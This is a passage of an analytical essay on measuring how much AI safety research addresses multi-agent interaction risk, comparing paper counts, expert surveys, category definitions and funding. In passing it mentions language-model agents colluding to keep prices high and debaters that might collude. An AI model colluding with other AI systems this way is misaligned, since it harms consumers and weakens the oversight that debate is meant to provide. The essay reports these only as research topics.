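Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew 11 categories from earlier research agendas and put each paper in the one that fit best. The count is now mainly of historical interest.

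| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Five smaller categories together | 11 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

"Multi-agent safety" here means understanding and reducing risks from interactions between AI systems, so it closely matches interaction risk. Delaney and colleagues put debate and amplification under "Enhancing human feedback", along with RLHF. The 31 papers in that category don't measure how much work went into debate, because the category also covers methods that companies already used in their products. The study has no category for serving many stakeholders. If it counted a paper about whose preferences a chatbot should follow, it would probably have put it under human feedback.

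The zero for multi-agent safety understates what the companies did, as Delaney and colleagues point out. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar tendencies among agents. The search missed work of this kind partly because some papers had a first author from outside the company and titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which didn't describe its work as safety research.

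The total isn't exact either. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a summary from the institute behind the study, gives only 61 papers because a bug in the code left some out. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy reported that the project's data file missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability from the period. Even if a search missed half of all papers at random, it would have a one in four chance of finding neither of two multi-agent papers, but only a 3% chance of finding none of five. The actual search was more likely to miss papers on games and cooperation, because their titles were less likely to contain the search terms. So the count shows that the companies published little under the name of multi-agent safety, but it doesn't measure how much they published under other names.

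On balance, Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress on multi-agent safety unless governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society contributed money or effort. Companies have some reason to work on it, because they gain from agents that cooperate well with others. But when systems from several companies cause harm together, people may not know whom to blame, as they would if a single company's system were at fault. Each company therefore has less of its reputation at stake, and regulators have more trouble writing rules.

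### A yearly list of safety research

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is larger and more recent. It covers papers and blog posts from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 and groups them into research agendas. The reviewers call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each. The lists for these agendas add up to 772 entries, not counting the separate lists for AI companies.

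The review has a heading called "Multi-agent first", with six agendas under it.

| Agenda | Aim | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fit AI to roles in good human practices and institutions | 8 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Derive rules for AI from an ideal civic agreement | 8 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how AI agents behave individually and in groups | 12 |
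| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit settings with several AI agents | 12 |
| Aligned to who? | Respect the variety of human values and cultures | 9 |
| Aligning what? | Extend alignment to institutions, economies and other systems | 13 |

The whole heading has 62 entries (8% of the total). Only the two agendas on multiple AIs clearly concern interaction between agents, and they have 24 entries (3%). "Aligned to who?" is the closest match for multi-principal alignment, with 9 entries (about 1%). The agendas on context and the social contract also deal with how AI should serve people who disagree. Including them brings multi-principal alignment to 25 entries, about as many as interaction between agents.

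Debate comes under a different heading, "Make AI solve it", so its 6 entries, less than 1% of the total, don't inflate the count for multi-agent risk. Interaction has four times as many entries as debate but far fewer than the most popular agendas. The review lists 57 entries for attempts to make current models misbehave and 44 for sparse coding, a single interpretability method.

These numbers are rough, because the agendas overlap. The fuller text of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper on preferences under both context and the social contract, and Buhl and colleagues' safety case under both debate and a theoretical agenda. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appears under weak-to-strong generalisation but not under debate. A paper on safe Pareto improvements, which help players' representatives avoid conflict, appears under the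 social contract, although it would fit at least as well under interaction. Entries also differ in size, since one of the six under debate is a series of posts. One reader complained that the section on his company's work contained invented titles, and wondered whether other sections had the same problem.

The search method matters more for interaction risk than these errors do. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the reviewers collected papers that mention "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from forums and newsletters. This search would probably miss an economist's study of pricing algorithms unless a safety researcher had shared it.

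### What experts would like to see funded

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which areas of technical safety and security deserved more work, not how much work each area received. Of 515 people invited, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose fields they knew and rated areas within them, from a list of 105, for importance and tractability on scales from 1 to 5. Importance was whether solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars in damage. Tractability was whether an extra 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant progress. *Expert Survey* multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

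| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 |
| Manage conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 10 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.88 | below 15 |

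The survey groups the three areas with "multi-agent" in their names under "Multi-Agent Interactions". It lists amplification, a close relative of debate, under "Scalable oversight and alignment techniques", so it separates such methods from interaction risk. The area closest to multi-principal alignment is "Manage conflicts between different values", though values can also conflict within one person.

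A high score doesn't show that an area gets little work. O'Brien and colleagues do say several promising areas receive too little money for the risks involved, and they recommend multi-agent test environments as a priority for the next two years. But they make the same recommendation for scalable oversight tools and for independent tests of dangerous capabilities.

The rankings also depend on very few respondents. Seven people rated the importance of multi-agent metrics, and if one of them had chosen 3 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have dropped to about 17.2 and its rank would have fallen from 7th to 14th. The survey also reports two different tractability scores for multi-agent security, 4.00 in its table and 4.14 in its text. Using the higher score would move the area from 8th to 6th.

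Respondents chose which fields to rate, so those who rated multi-agent areas probably worked on them and may have rated them higher as a result. That can't fully explain the ratings, because the nine people who rated amplification presumably knew that subject too, yet they gave it only 3.22 for tractability. The survey is modest evidence that people who know interaction risk think more money would help, but it doesn't show how much money there is already.

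### A survey that files debate under multi-agent alignment

The sources so far treat debate separately from interaction risk, but other surveys combine them. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 publications on making AI agents follow human values. It uses "AI agent", "agent systems" and "multi-agent systems" interchangeably, so a reader can't tell from the terms alone whether a work involves one agent or many.

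One subsection covers value alignment for multi-agent systems. Its stated aim is to keep agents' behaviour consistent with human values and with the goals of the whole system. These are some of the methods it describes:

| Method | What it does | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Agents criticise an answer until a referee or a majority vote settles it | Alignment technique, or a way to get better answers |
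| Division of roles | One agent plans, another checks the plan for safety, and a third plays the user | Alignment technique |
| Supervisor agents | Higher-level agents oversee and correct how others use tools | Alignment technique |
| Altruistic Gradient Adjustment | Changes how agents learn, to reduce conflict in mixed-motive settings | Multi-agent risk |
| CoDe | Keeps agents coordinated when messages arrive late | Multi-agent risk |

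The last column, which isn't part of the survey, applies the earlier distinction between agents used as a method and agents whose interaction is the problem.

Zeng and colleagues discuss debate under the name "Adversarial Learning". The main benefits they report are fewer invented facts and better accuracy, for example in medicine and law. Debate could give the dock manager a more accurate answer about the solvent, but it wouldn't stop Arden's and Birch's agents from rushing. A method that trained each agent to take account of the other's losses might stop them. Someone who counted papers by the survey's headings would record both methods as multi-agent value alignment.

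The grouping suits the survey's purpose. Zeng and colleagues want to know how a system of several agents can produce acceptable results, and agents that check each other can help. They also understand the difference, and explain in a later section on game theory that agents with aligned values can still fail as a group. Their discussion of values covers part of the multi-principal problem too, since they divide values into universal ones, those of nations and industries, and those of particular organisations. But someone counting papers by the survey's heading would miss all of these distinctions.

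The mixing also affects how neglected the topic appears in the survey. Zeng and colleagues write that few studies have specifically addressed value alignment in multi-agent systems built on language models. That claim is easier to defend if one counts fewer debate papers, yet such papers make up a good part of the survey's subsection on the topic.

*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) mixes the subjects in a similar way. It lists debate and amplification under "Agent to Agent Agreement", which means that agents understand each other's intentions and outputs well enough to make coherent decisions together. When debate is meant to help a human overseer, however, easy agreement can be a sign of failure. The paper also lists debate in a table of applications that need better safeguards, so it treats debate both as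 a way to make multi-agent systems responsible and as an example of a system that isn't yet responsible.

### How the definition changes the share

Suppose a reader collects 100 AI safety papers and finds that 12 have the tag "multi-agent". Seven of the 12 are about debate and other forms of oversight, three are about serving many stakeholders, and two are about harmful interaction between agents. The reader then finds 20 relevant papers from outside the safety field, on algorithmic collusion, multi-agent learning and the security of agents.

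| Papers counted | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything tagged "multi-agent" | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Interaction only | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Interaction, with the 20 outside papers | 22 | 120 | 18% |
| Interaction, with everything the outside fields published | 22 | 2,100 | 1% |

The rows differ only in which papers the reader counts. The share drops from 12% to 2% when the reader leaves out debate and work on many stakeholders, and rises to 18% when the reader adds 20 outside papers. The 18% depends on how the reader chose those papers. The reader picked them because they were about interaction, so each one adds to both the number of interaction papers and the total. If the outside fields published 2,000 papers altogether and the reader added them all, the share would fall to about 1%.

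The 18% is a fair measure of how much of the safety-relevant work I found is about interaction, but not of how much of their effort these fields spend on it. To someone deciding whether to fund another study, both shares may matter less than now knowing of 22 relevant papers instead of 2.

The classification of a single paper can also change the counts substantially. Suppose one of the seven papers on debate studies whether the debaters collude. That paper is about both an alignment technique and interaction risk, and counting it under both raises the number of interaction papers in the original 100 from 2 to 3, a 50% increase.

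### Does outside research apply to advanced AI?

Those 20 papers belong in the count only if they are useful for understanding advanced AI, and arguably they are. The incentives that keep two sellers from undercutting each other don't depend on what kind of program sets the price, and Keppo and colleagues used the same threshold for language-model sellers that economists use for firms. Researchers had evidence from German petrol stations, a real market, years before language-model agents ran shops. Work on agent security may apply even more directly, since networks of newer agents also pass messages that an attacker can forge.

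However, older programs differ from modern agents in ways that could change the results. Hu and colleagues note that traditional multi-agent systems followed fixed protocols, whereas agents built on language models can behave unpredictably. Delaney and colleagues write that AI systems, unlike people and companies, can interact with perfect copies of themselves and might be able to show each other their code.

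The evidence on pricing supports both answers. Older theory correctly identified patience and the ability to observe a rival as causes of collusion. But a regulator who relied on results for ordinary pricing algorithms would have underestimated how high language-model agents could keep prices in Bichler and colleagues' market.

Outside research therefore seems more reliable for explaining why agents fail than for predicting how often they will. A count could reflect this by listing outside papers separately and marking those since tested on modern agents. If the reader in the example found that only half of the 20 papers applied to modern agents, interaction would account for 12 of 110 papers, or 11%.

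### Who pays for the work?

Funding would be a better measure of effort than the number of papers, because a paper can take one person a week or a large team a year. But little information about funding is public. Shallow Review doesn't collect funding figures, though the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names funders for many agendas and often estimates how many full-time researchers work on them.

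| Agenda | Funders named | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Google and others | No estimate |
| Aligning to context | ARIA (a British public research agency), OpenAI, Survival and Flourishing Fund | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures | 10 |
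| Sparse coding, for comparison | AI companies, Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving and others | 50–100 |

These estimates are rough, because the people who made them spent two hours on each agenda. Still, the gap between 10 researchers and 50 or more is wide enough to support the claim that few people within AI safety work on the theory of interaction. The two multi-principal agendas in the table are no larger, so the estimates don't support the idea that multi-principal work is crowding out that theoretical work.

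Public money also supports debate research by paying staff. The review lists people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among those who work on debate, and their salaries wouldn't appear in a list of grants.

Funders' programme descriptions make it hard to separate the three subjects. One of the three aims in the research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, covers both oversight of AI systems with superhuman abilities and work on multi-agent risks. A grant under that aim could pay for improving debate methods, studying agents that compete, or both.

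The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on interaction risk, but counting its whole budget as money for that topic would overstate the amount unless every grant was on it. Cooperative AI began as a wider field. Delaney and colleagues explain that the field's first research agenda also covered cooperation between people and AI, and the use of AI to help people cooperate with each other.

The available funding figures are for other subjects or for broad programmes, so they don't show how much money goes to any of the three subjects. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave grants worth 25 million dollars for testing how well language-model agents do realistic tasks. They also report that it planned to spend 40 million dollars across 21 areas of safety research, but they don't give the amount for each area. According to Delaney and colleagues, ARIA put 59 million pounds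 into a programme that aims to give formal guarantees about AI systems.

### Have more agents led to more research?

Companies deployed many more AI agents in 2025 and 2026, and there are signs that research on their interactions is growing too. The 2025 review added the heading "Multi-agent first." Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, and "Multi-Agent Stability" is one of its ten principles. Several of the experiments described earlier, including those with language-model sellers and with groups of up to 256 players, date from 2026.

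Growth in the work is harder to measure. The yearly Shallow Review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. It attributes the latest jump to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, which it puts at around 20% a year. At that rate, the 2025 review would have had about 360 links, so the other 440 would be due to the wider search or other changes in method.

The new heading is weak evidence of growth for the same reason. The reviewers rearrange their categories every year, and some of the work under "Multi-agent first" might have appeared in an earlier edition under another name. A principle in a set of guidelines shows that its writers take the problem seriously, but writing one requires no new research. More people probably study interaction now than in 2024, but these sources can't show whether its share of AI safety has risen, because the rest of the field was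 growing too.

### What would a sound count need?

To count the work soundly, researchers should define their categories before reading the papers. They should record separately whether each paper is about harmful interaction, serving several principals, or using several AI systems for alignment or oversight. Papers that only try to make a team of agents perform better need their own category, or they will end up in one of the others.

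Mixed papers, such as a study of colluding debaters, should get more than one label. The shares may then add up to more than 100%, so readers also need the number of separate papers. Two people should label the papers independently and report how often they disagreed. Delaney and colleagues similarly used a language model to check their categories and changed some of them as a result, but they allowed each paper only one category.

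Anyone estimating a share of research also needs to name the whole. "Three per cent of the entries in a list of AI safety research" is clear, while "three per cent of research" isn't. They should publish their search terms and test them on papers they already know to be relevant. Testing before they report a total would show, for example, whether a search for multi-agent safety misses both Melting Pot and the petrol station study.

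A count should include the dates it covers. The 2025 review stopped at the end of November, so it contains nothing that researchers wrote in response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Measuring growth requires at least two counts made in the same way, so anyone who widens the search in the second year should also run the wider search on the first year.
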